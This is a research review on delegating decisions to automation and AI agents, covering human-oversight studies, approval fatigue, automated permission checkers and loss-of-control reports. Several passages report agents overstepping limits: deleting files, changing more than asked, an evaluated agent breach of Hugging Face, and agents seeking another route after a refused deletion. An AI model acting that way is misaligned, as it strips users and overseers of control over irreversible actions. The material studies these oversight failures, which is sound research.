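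Chin and colleagues' definition supports a broader objection to the claim that delegation reduces control. If control is the ability to set goals and achieve them, delegation can increase it by bringing more goals within reach. A delivery company can't steer its trucks from head office, but it can deliver far more parcels than its owner could alone. Chin and colleagues also cite the philosopher Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which people have to give up some control at a lower level to gain it at a higher one. For example, managers who dictate every step to a skilled employee may get a worse solution to a difficult problem than those who leave the employee some discretion.

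This objection is right about many goals, but the gain may be smaller than it first appears. The payments company Klarna reported that its AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month. The assistant resolved routine queries in under two minutes, while people averaged eleven. Klarna slowed its hiring, but according to Chin and colleagues, service then became much worse in unusual cases and the company committed to rehiring staff. Its early figures mostly reflected its increased capacity for common questions, not its reduced capacity for rare ones.

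Some automation removes control without making any decisions. Shneiderman puts airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers in a category with high automation and low human control, because they must act before a person could intervene. If the nightly script permanently deletes old files while everyone is asleep, nobody can stop it either. Speed, inattention and irreversibility therefore take away people's ability to intervene, and an autonomous machine may involve none of them.

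Open delegation adds the possibility that no person made the choice at any stage. Engineers decided in advance which crashes should set off an airbag, and they could test that decision. When an agent deletes old invoices because it judges them to be worth less than the space they occupy, the company chose to let the agent decide, but it chose neither the deletion nor a rule that required it.

### Whether more control is better

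Direct control can be dangerous. Nyholm takes an example from the computer scientist Yampolskiy, in which a passenger in a self-driving car on a motorway tells it to stop. If the car obeys at once, it may cause a major crash. Shneiderman likewise warns against excessive human control and approves of devices that limit it. Pilots, for instance, can't engage reverse thrust until a sensor in the landing gear indicates that the plane is on the ground.

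Nyholm mainly asks whether control is good in itself. Many philosophers value self-control for its own sake, whereas controlling another adult is usually wrong even if the results are useful. Nyholm suggests that people may sometimes act through an AI system as an extension of themselves. Controlling the system would then be a form of self-control, and an organisation that lost control of its AI would have failed to govern itself. A robot that closely resembles a person is different, because complete control over it may symbolise control over people. Nyholm doubts that robots will have minds like ours, so the concern is mainly about what such control represents.

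Control over a storage agent is mostly of practical value. But if self-control is valuable in itself, a person who hands most of their decisions to an agent may lose something even when the agent decides well. For example, someone whose agent chooses their friends, work and opinions might have less of a life of their own.

### From less control to worse outcomes

Losing control does not always cause harm. Chin and colleagues note that a broken thermostat doesn't automatically freeze the people in the building. The overall goal can still be met after control of one part is lost, as when a truck breaks down and another delivers its load. To show that delegation makes outcomes worse, one must also show that the agent makes some bad choices, that these choices matter, that nobody corrects them in time, and that the harm outweighs the benefits.

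A rough calculation shows how much depends on correction. If an agent makes $n$ choices, a share $p$ of them are bad, people reverse a share $r$ of the bad ones in time, and each remaining one costs $c$, the expected loss is

$$n\,p\,(1-r)\,c$$

Suppose the storage agent deletes 2,000 folders a year and 1% of those deletions, or 20, are mistakes. If staff restore 18 of those folders and each of the other two costs $500, the company loses $1,000, which is worthwhile if the agent saves $5,000. If the agent makes the same choices but deletes folders permanently, staff can't restore any of them and the company loses $10,000.

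The company should also compare the agent with the administrator who would otherwise do the work, who would make mistakes too and might never find the expensive recordings. But comparing average results can miss a rare disaster. If one missing folder could lead to a $50,000 fine, the company may sensibly keep decisions about that folder for itself and delegate the rest.

### Pressure to delegate

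The company might not feel free to choose so carefully. If a competitor lets its agents act without approval and its prices fall, a company that checks every action may lose customers. Each company can have good reasons to remove a check, even if all of them would prefer that everyone kept it.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks. "Competitive dynamics" tied for the highest average severity. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years if organisations took no additional measures. These estimates are subjective, and they concern a race in which AI developers or states rush to release unsafe systems, which is a narrower problem than ordinary companies delegating to keep up with rivals.

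The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as when AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The storage company's trouble with its invoices falls far short of this. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) explains the distinction between active and passive loss of control from the report's 2025 edition. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that evade or oppose human oversight. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions because of competition or trust, and the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee effectively, even if no AI system resists oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also warns that people could lose control by deliberately releasing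 highly agentic systems.

Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies relevant to active loss of control and judged it "weakly plausible". That rating describes the evidence, which came from models available up to mid-2025, not the probability of losing control. They left out passive loss of control, which is harder to study in a laboratory because it depends on what happens to many institutions over years.

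In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, as it defines the term. That September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, an expert body set up by the UN General Assembly, was more worried. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) followed a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was evaluating. The panel concluded that stopping the incident did not show that people could reliably control agents, though it did not predict a severe loss of control. The two assessments differ partly because they define loss of control differently. The panel includes any situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, even if they could later recover control.

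### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that something like passive loss of control could happen to humanity as a whole. People influence economies, states and culture partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and buying, and partly because these institutions need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do more of that work, institutions have less reason to serve people. A government that raises most of its revenue from automated companies, for example, depends less on its citizens' goodwill. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in an existential catastrophe without a hostile AI, a sudden takeover or any single transformative advance.

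*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks (2025)* describes one version of the process. In it, more capable AI spreads through the economy and displaces people from paid work until many can't afford basic necessities. Because no single agent causes the harm, much of the prevention would involve managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met.

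A company can switch off its own agent in a moment, but that power gives little protection here because doing without the agent may require rehiring staff who have found other jobs or lost the skill. In terms of the veto condition, the time needed to act grows with every year of dependence. Klarna could recruit customer-service staff because plenty of people still knew how to do the work. An economy that had stopped training such people would need years to manage without agents, and the first country to try would bear the cost while its competitors kept using theirs.

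*Why do we need social singularity? (2026)* criticises the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh, who describes how smaller disruptions could add up to a catastrophe. It points out that these and similar accounts assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose their influence. That assumption is open to doubt. AI depends on chip factories, power stations and functioning governments, so a disruption large enough to impoverish most people might also slow AI down. People losing their income would also probably use their votes while these still counted.

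Neither reply is decisive. An economy can keep growing while many people in it become poorer, and voters may not agree on what to resist when each new use of AI seems helpful. But Kulveit and colleagues' conclusion requires, besides a long series of delegations, that people lose the means of reversing them, including money, skills and political power, and that they fail to react while they still can.

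## How well people supervise automated systems

A person who supervises a machine has to notice when it goes wrong and know what to do about it. Automation can weaken both abilities, because people lose practice at work they no longer do and stop following its details. Bainbridge (1983) explained how this happens in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants with some examples from aircraft. Researchers have since tested parts of the argument in laboratories, simulators and hospitals, with mixed results.

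### The ironies of automation

According to Bainbridge, designers may see a plant's operator as unreliable and try to remove them from the system. But designers make mistakes too, and they can't automate everything. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that designers don't know how to automate, and perhaps little support. The operator usually has to check that the automatic system is working, and take over or call someone else when it isn't.

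Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill. When experienced operators move a plant to a new setting, they make few adjustments and its output changes smoothly. Beginners overshoot the target, correct too far and overshoot again. Manual skill fades without practice, so an expert who has only watched the plant for years may perform like a beginner. If the output swings, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they misjudged their last adjustment. They are also probably taking over because something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

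Operators also need to know how the plant works and what it is currently doing. They learn how it works by controlling it and seeing the results, and they remember best what they use often. In 1983, former manual operators were supervising many automated plants, and Bainbridge reported concern that these plants depended on skills the next generation would never acquire. Finding out what a plant is doing also takes time, and manual operators would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do so. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm must decide with much less information.

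Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can detect abnormal readings for them, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Managers can require operators to keep a log so that they pay attention, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, a controller might offset a slow leak by pumping in more water, so the level looks normal until the pump reaches its limit.

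The most serious irony Bainbridge describes is that a company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its work. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task. The operator can't repeat the computer's calculations in real time and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. If the company automated those decisions because human judgement wasn't good enough, it isn't clear why human judgement should overrule them.

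That argument is too strong for some kinds of work, because people can often recognise a bad result even if they couldn't have produced a good one. An administrator who could never compare the costs of storing 10,000 folders can still see that the backups are gone. The argument applies better to decisions that nobody can judge until their effects appear much later.

Supervising may also be unpleasant, since it is boring but carries a lot of responsibility. Bainbridge knew of one plant where operators switched the process to manual on night shifts unless managers were present.

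### Taking over after a failure

Researchers call the difficulty of resuming control from a machine the out-of-the-loop performance problem. They often attribute it to a loss of situation awareness, which is a supervisor's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. One way to measure situation awareness is to pause a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask people about the situation. A pilot might have to give the plane's altitude, say whether it is safe, and predict where the plane will be in a minute.

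Endsley and Kiris tested this explanation in 1995. They had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes decisions using specialists' rules, and varied how much control people had. After the expert system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions. More automation came with both lower awareness and worse performance after the failure. The rank correlations were about −0.84, where −1 would mean that every increase in automation came with a decline.

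The amount of automation didn't significantly affect how hard people said they were working, which suggests that overload wasn't the cause. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had gone from actively processing information to passively receiving it. For example, someone who is given a route can follow it without learning much about where the other roads go, which they would need to find out to choose a route themselves.

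### Complacency and automation bias

People may also fail to notice that a machine needs correcting. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on two related problems. Automation complacency is monitoring a machine too little because it seems to be working well. Automation bias is a tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of looking for other evidence. It leads to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, when they follow wrong advice.

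Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with an automated one for a person's attention. It affects both experts and beginners, and practice alone doesn't overcome it. Automation bias also affects experts, and it can influence teams as well as individuals. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. A company therefore can't rely on telling supervisors to be careful, or on adding a second supervisor who sees the same advice.

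What is called "complacency" can be a sensible decision to check reliable work less, as in Aghion and Tirole's model. If a machine makes one mistake in every 1,000 decisions and checking each decision takes five minutes, catching every mistake takes a supervisor about 83 hours per mistake. That is worthwhile if the mistake would destroy a reactor, but not if it would misfile a receipt. However, people may keep checking less when the machine is working in conditions where it fails much more often.

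Ordinary drivers supervise automation when they use cars that steer and control their own speed but still need a driver to watch the road. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier research on these cars as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the system was on. Some found undesirable changes in mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

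### The lumberjack effect

If automation helps while it works but leaves people less prepared for its failures, more automation should increase both effects. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues give the example of a system that helps surgeons keep track of where they are inside a patient's body. A more automated version should make surgeons faster and more accurate when it works but harm their performance more when it fails.

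The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis in which Onnasch, Wickens and two others combined 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation (DOA). A system had a higher DOA if it did more of the work at one stage, such as analysing information, or if it also took over a later stage, such as choosing what to do.

The experiments measured very different things, from the time people took to find a fault to the accuracy of their decisions. The researchers therefore converted the results to rankings and calculated Kendall's tau for each experiment. If no results are tied, this is

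$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs of conditions in which the more automated one ranked higher on the measure, and $D$ is the number in which it ranked lower. An experiment with four degrees of automation has six pairs. If more automation improved performance in five of them and worsened it in one, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
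|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The averages were all in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, although the one for workload narrowly missed statistical significance. Results varied a lot between experiments. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, didn't change in four and rose in two.

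The largest differences appeared when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. Among the six experiments that covered this change, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. This fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation, because a person who still has to choose needs to understand the situation. But only two of the six seem to have measured how people coped after a complete breakdown, so the −0.90 average is much less reliable than it looks.

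Rankings also discard the size of an effect, which a designer would need to know. Suppose more automation saves 10 minutes on every routine job but adds 200 minutes whenever it fails. If it fails in a share $q$ of jobs, it saves time overall as long as

$$10\,(1 - q) > 200\,q$$

which is true if it fails in fewer than about 4.8% of jobs. If a failure added only 20 minutes, the automation would be worth having even if it failed in almost a third of jobs. Tau could be the same in both cases. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence that there is a cost, at least in this kind of experiment, but it can't show whether the cost is worth paying.

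### The nuclear control-room studies

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants, and only three used experts. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the lumberjack effect on licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. Eight crews worked through operating procedures, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer help. In each scenario, a pressure relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to work out that they could compensate by closing another valve. Further disturbances followed, so the stuck valve kept causing problems.

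Jamieson and Skraaning found that situation awareness increased with the degree of automation, whereas the lumberjack hypothesis predicts that it decreases. They also didn't find the expected effects on workload or on how well crews dealt with the failure.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, had already presented this experiment alongside three other nuclear studies. In another experiment with computerised procedures, automation made routine work more efficient but had no effect on workload, situation awareness or performance after a failure. However, the participants worked alone and didn't have to use the computerised system. Jamieson and Skraaning's slides also describe them as mostly engineers in one place and as licensed operators in another, so it is hard to use the experiment as evidence about experts.

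In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half its full power while operators watched and helped when something failed. The test was demanding because the operators weren't used to a system that actively controlled the whole plant. The researchers used measures of awareness and performance, video recordings and interviews to look for moments when operators had lost track of what the automation was doing. They identified 17 probable cases and had experts examine them, but Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance did not occur.

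The remaining study, from 1998, raises a problem with measuring automation. Three specialists had classified six realistic scenarios as having high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check these classifications by counting how many automatic devices were active, how long they ran, and how often operators did something by hand instead. They could justify almost any classification, depending on the formula they used. Automation is much harder to separate from the task in a real plant than in a laboratory, where an experimenter can add automation without changing the task.

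### The reply and what remains of the dispute

Wickens and colleagues replied that the 2020 study was not a proper test. They had five objections:

- The relief valve failed, not the computerised procedure system that was supposed to be the automation.
- The measure of situation awareness asked operators which readings were important, not what the readings were.
- The operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation.
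- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference in performance.
- The study didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't compare routine work with failures.

The objection about situation awareness is the most damaging, since it concerns the study's most surprising result. An operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. The operators also gave their ratings after each scenario, when they had already had time to work out what happened. The result may still show something about how well they understood the plant, but it's weak evidence that automation helped them follow events as they happened.

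It is harder to settle whether the stuck valve counts as a failure of the automation. If the procedure system keeps working, it may help a crew deal with a broken valve, in which case more automation should improve the crew's response. But the stuck valve also prevented the system from continuing to its next step, so the crew did encounter a limit of the automation. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) uses three aviation events to argue that researchers sometimes define failure too narrowly. An autopilot can work exactly as designed and still endanger a plane because a sensor gave it a false reading, which for the pilots is effectively an automation failure.

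The small number of crews is probably not the whole explanation. A later analysis added data from two more scenarios, which gave it much more statistical power, and still found no significant effect on response time or performance. Jamieson and Skraaning gave little weight to what operators reported because the operators' performance hadn't changed. Those reports could reflect unfamiliarity with a new system, but they could also be an early sign of a problem that the scenarios weren't hard enough to expose. Without a measure of routine performance, the study couldn't demonstrate a full trade-off, but it could still test whether performance after a failure gets worse.

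Expertise may account for much of the difference between these studies and the meta-analysis. A licensed operator knows how a plant behaves and can regain an understanding of its current state faster than a student with an hour's training. Crews can also share the monitoring. In the 2020 study, however, a valve stuck in every scenario, so the crews had reason to expect the failure after the first scenario. People often miss a machine's first failure and detect later ones more easily. Operators who see one failure in ten years might do much worse than these crews, even if they know the plant well.

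Another realistic study found benefits with few signs of drawbacks. Balfe's *Impact of Automation* reports a simulation in which railway signallers worked with different levels of automation. They reported less workload as automation increased, even when train services were disrupted, and their performance varied least at the highest level. A middle level brought much of the benefit and might be cheaper and simpler to build.

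Jamieson and Skraaning conclude more broadly that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are too unpredictable for anyone to deduce how people will perform in them from general laws. They would rather build up knowledge by studying each kind of work. Their argument seems a good reason to test a design with the people who will use it, but a handful of nuclear studies can't show that the lumberjack effect disappears among experts. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open for complex workplaces. The evidence for the effect is reasonably good for novices doing fairly simple tasks.

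### Loss of skill

Experiments that last a few hours can detect a loss of awareness but are too short to detect skills fading over months or years. Bainbridge argued that skills would fade but did not measure it. In one of the few direct tests in a real workplace, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors performing colonoscopies at four centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for growths called adenomas, some of which can turn into cancer. The centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it.

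Budzyń and colleagues compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The difference of 6 percentage points is statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). The doctors were experienced, so it is hard to attribute the result to people who had never learned to work without AI.

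This was an observational study, though, and nobody assigned doctors at random to use AI or avoid it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some differences between patients, but they couldn't rule out other changes between the two periods, such as in patients' health or the pressure of work. The study also can't distinguish a loss of skill from a change in habits. A doctor used to a system that highlights growths may search less carefully without it, but still recognise every growth they look at. Reminding that doctor to search might be enough, whereas a doctor who had lost the skill would need practice. Three months is a short time to forget how to do a familiar job, so a change in attention seems at least as likely as a loss of knowledge.

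Even if the decline is real, patients might gain more from examinations with AI than they lose from those without it. But a hospital that expects its doctors to take over when the system is down, or to notice what it misses, has to count the decline as a drawback of using AI.

### Designs that help

The meta-analysis suggests leaving the choice of action to a person when recovery from failure is important, even if a machine gathers and analyses the information. An experiment with a simulated combat flight supports this. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) found that pilots responded faster in a monitoring task when the computer found and identified the target but left the timing of the weapon release to them than when the computer did everything.

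Bainbridge describes a study in which help from a computer made operators perform worse, because they still made each decision themselves and now had to check the computer's decisions as well. In other research she cites, people did better by hand when they controlled only one simple process, but better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where they had many things to attend to. Automation seems most useful when people are overloaded, but that is also when they have the least attention to spare for checking it.

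Displays can make checking easier. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that a cockpit should show pilots what the automation is doing both when it fails and when it works as designed but creates a dangerous situation. Experiments have often found that people understand a machine better, and recover better from its mistakes, if it shows its goals and reasons. Bainbridge wanted computers to make decisions using methods and speeds their operators could follow, even where a faster method existed. She also warned that operators may learn little about a plant from a screen that does all the interpreting for them, because people remember information better if they have to think about it.

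To keep operators skilled, Bainbridge recommended that they control the plant by hand for a short part of each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is too risky. Simple simulators can teach how a plant generally behaves, but learning fast reactions requires a realistic one. Operators cannot rehearse faults that nobody has anticipated, so training also has to cover general problem-solving strategies. Bainbridge calls it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to intervene and so get almost no practice at work.

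Practice can't help if a failure leaves a person too little time to use a veto. Bainbridge thought that a plant that can go wrong within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She concluded that nobody should build the plant if engineers can't provide such a response and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

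## How people supervise AI agents

Unlike a failing power plant, an AI agent can stop before a risky step and wait for a person, but it may ask so often that the person stops reading the requests. Supervision also involves more than answering them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, describes four kinds of oversight work: setting limits before handing over a task, planning it with the agent, watching and intervening while the agent works, and reviewing the result. At the storage company, the administrator could block access to the backups, agree with the agent on which folders to examine, follow the log while the agent deletes files, or check the drive the next morning. Most of the evidence on how well people supervise agents comes from programming.

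### From approving to monitoring

For its February 2026 study of agents' autonomy, Anthropic sampled about a million actions that agents took through its models, along with 500,000 Claude Code sessions. Privacy rules kept staff from reading this material, so a Claude model classified it.

Between October 2025 and January 2026, Claude Code's longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the top one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was steady and didn't jump when new models came out, which suggests that better models were only part of the explanation and that people were also trusting Claude Code with more.

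People also supervised differently as they gained experience. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of Claude Code's stretches of work, compared with 5% for newcomers.

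Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent. New users who approve every step rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic concludes that good oversight requires people to be able to intervene when it matters, and it advises governments not to require that people approve every action.

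The data fit this interpretation, but interruptions are weak evidence of careful monitoring. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of those corrections may have stopped a harmful action, but the study doesn't show how many harmful actions users failed to stop. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may have differed from other users from the start.

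In the study, people were less involved in harder tasks. A person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the actions sometimes counted a person as involved when no one was. At least 33% of actions on the most complex tasks therefore had no human involvement that the model could detect, although a customer may have reviewed the work later.

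Claude Code also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. About a third of its stops offered the user a choice between approaches. These questions let the user make some decisions, but only those the agent recognises as worth asking about. For example, a storage agent that considers five-year-old invoices worthless has no reason to ask about them.

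In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. They mostly intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), taken a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% had intervened over a risky or destructive command.

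Wu and colleagues surveyed developers and found that those who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without looking closely, and were no more likely to use other safeguards. The survey relies on self-reports, and these developers may compensate by watching agents more closely, which the researchers didn't test in the same way. The findings are still a reason to doubt that monitoring fully replaces approval.

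### Approval fatigue

People who receive many permission requests may stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and reports that users accepted 93% of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is inattentive. If one request in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of requests, and one who approves everything without looking approves 100%. Someone who approves 97% could be catching every dangerous request and also refusing a few harmless ones. The approval rate mostly reflects how many requests are acceptable. Measuring attention requires knowing how often people approve requests they should refuse.

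Users treat plans differently from single actions. When Claude Code presents a plan before starting work, they reject it 39% of the time. Evidently they are willing to say no to the agent, at least when they can judge what it proposes. They can judge a plan because it describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and they know what they wanted. A plan is also easy to change, because the work hasn't started. Some of the difference may exist because plans need changing more often than single actions do, and a user who rejects a plan may only prefer another design. Still, the difference suggests that people may do better to focus on the plan than on each step.

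Permission requests can be much harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases, the user had let the agent act without asking permission. In 31, including some of those 80, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script doesn't show what the script contains, so even an attentive user may not know what they are approving.

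To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests.

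The decline is consistent with fatigue, although testers who reached 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. But fatigue within the session can't be the whole explanation, because about five out of six dangerous commands got through even early on. Some testers may have brought the habit of clicking quickly from earlier work. They also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so some may have been less careful than they would be at work, or assumed that the command could do no damage.

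People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

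The results may differ because Yan's participants read descriptions in plain language, made only 18 decisions, and had reason to stay alert, since more than a third of the actions overstepped. Overstepping was also often harmless. Of the participants who approved every action, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, and many of them may have been glad that it offered. The two results suggest that the rate at which people catch bad actions depends heavily on how requests are worded and how often they come up, but they don't give a general rate.

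Yan also tested whether people could avoid repeated requests by setting rules in advance. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. This group blocked only about 40% of the overstepping actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them anyway, and they approved two-thirds of the overstepping actions that the agent asked about. For example, 59% of those asked to let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet agreed, compared with 35% in the group that had to decide on every action. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment can't show this. Yan added some participants to the rule-setting group later, so the assignment wasn't fully random.

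General caution may do little to stop developers from approving an agent's actions without close review. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference could be due to chance. Reading a password file or deleting a database may leave no trace in the finished code, so code review can't make up for a careless approval. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without looking closely, even after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long each developer had used agents.

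Asking a tired reviewer to check more actions can make oversight less safe, according to *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which used a model rather than real reviewers. Anthropic's figures can illustrate this. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, of which 10 are dangerous and evenly spread, and the reviewer catches 17% of dangerous requests among the first 50 and 5% after that. If the agent asks about every action, the reviewer catches 1.1 dangerous ones on average. If it asks only about the 20 that look riskiest, and these include eight of the dangerous ones, the reviewer catches about 1.4, even though the other two are never reviewed. Both results are poor, but the second requires a fifth as many reviews.

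This makes it important to choose the right actions to ask about. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use a general-purpose agent for five everyday tasks. The students most wanted it to ask before emailing a professor, rating their wish for approval at 4.65 out of 5. Checking that an assignment was ready to submit had higher stakes, but they could verify the result themselves and were less concerned. Some students rated the agent's output as successful but still regretted delegating, because it hadn't shown them what it was about to do. With only five tasks, the study can't separate the effect of an action being irreversible from the effect of other people seeing it. Asking before either kind of action seems a sensible start.

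Software could also ask for permission less often by learning from past answers, but those answers may be misleading. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about permission requests. They warn developers not to treat repeated approval as standing permission, because it may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. They also want users to be able to rule out a whole approach, not just a single action. Otherwise, if an administrator refuses one deletion, the agent may look for another way to delete the same folder.

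### Automated checkers in place of people

In Claude Code's "auto mode", a second AI model takes over most approvals from the user. Fixed rules allow routine actions, such as reading files and editing those in the user's own project, and the second model checks the rest. It first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then reviews anything it flagged more carefully. It has access to the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something it shouldn't. After a block, the agent usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

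Anthropic first tested this design on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. The checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the 52 cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. For example, a user who says "clean up" may not mean to permit a particular deletion. At the time, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high.

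In the August test, Anthropic compared the checker with the 1,053 testers on the same dangerous commands. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Its published totals are enough to work out how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If both had reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have stopped

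$$143 + 937 - 137 = 943$$

or 89.6%. Adding the person to the checker would have stopped only six more commands. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 that the checker missed, since they caught 13.6% overall. The commands that got past the checker therefore seem to have been harder for people to spot as well. A person who reads each request properly might add much more, but most of the testers evidently didn't.

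This is good evidence that the checker catches obviously dangerous commands better than inattentive people do. But Anthropic was testing its own product and has a commercial interest in agents that people don't have to watch. The test also favoured the checker by using plainly dangerous commands and leaving out actions that look harmless unless one knows, for example, that an auditor has asked for certain invoices.

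Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and those who approved manually may have done so because their work was riskier. The safety systems may also flag the two kinds of session for different reasons. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a response to the announcement, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't keep people safe. He points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the checker, and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

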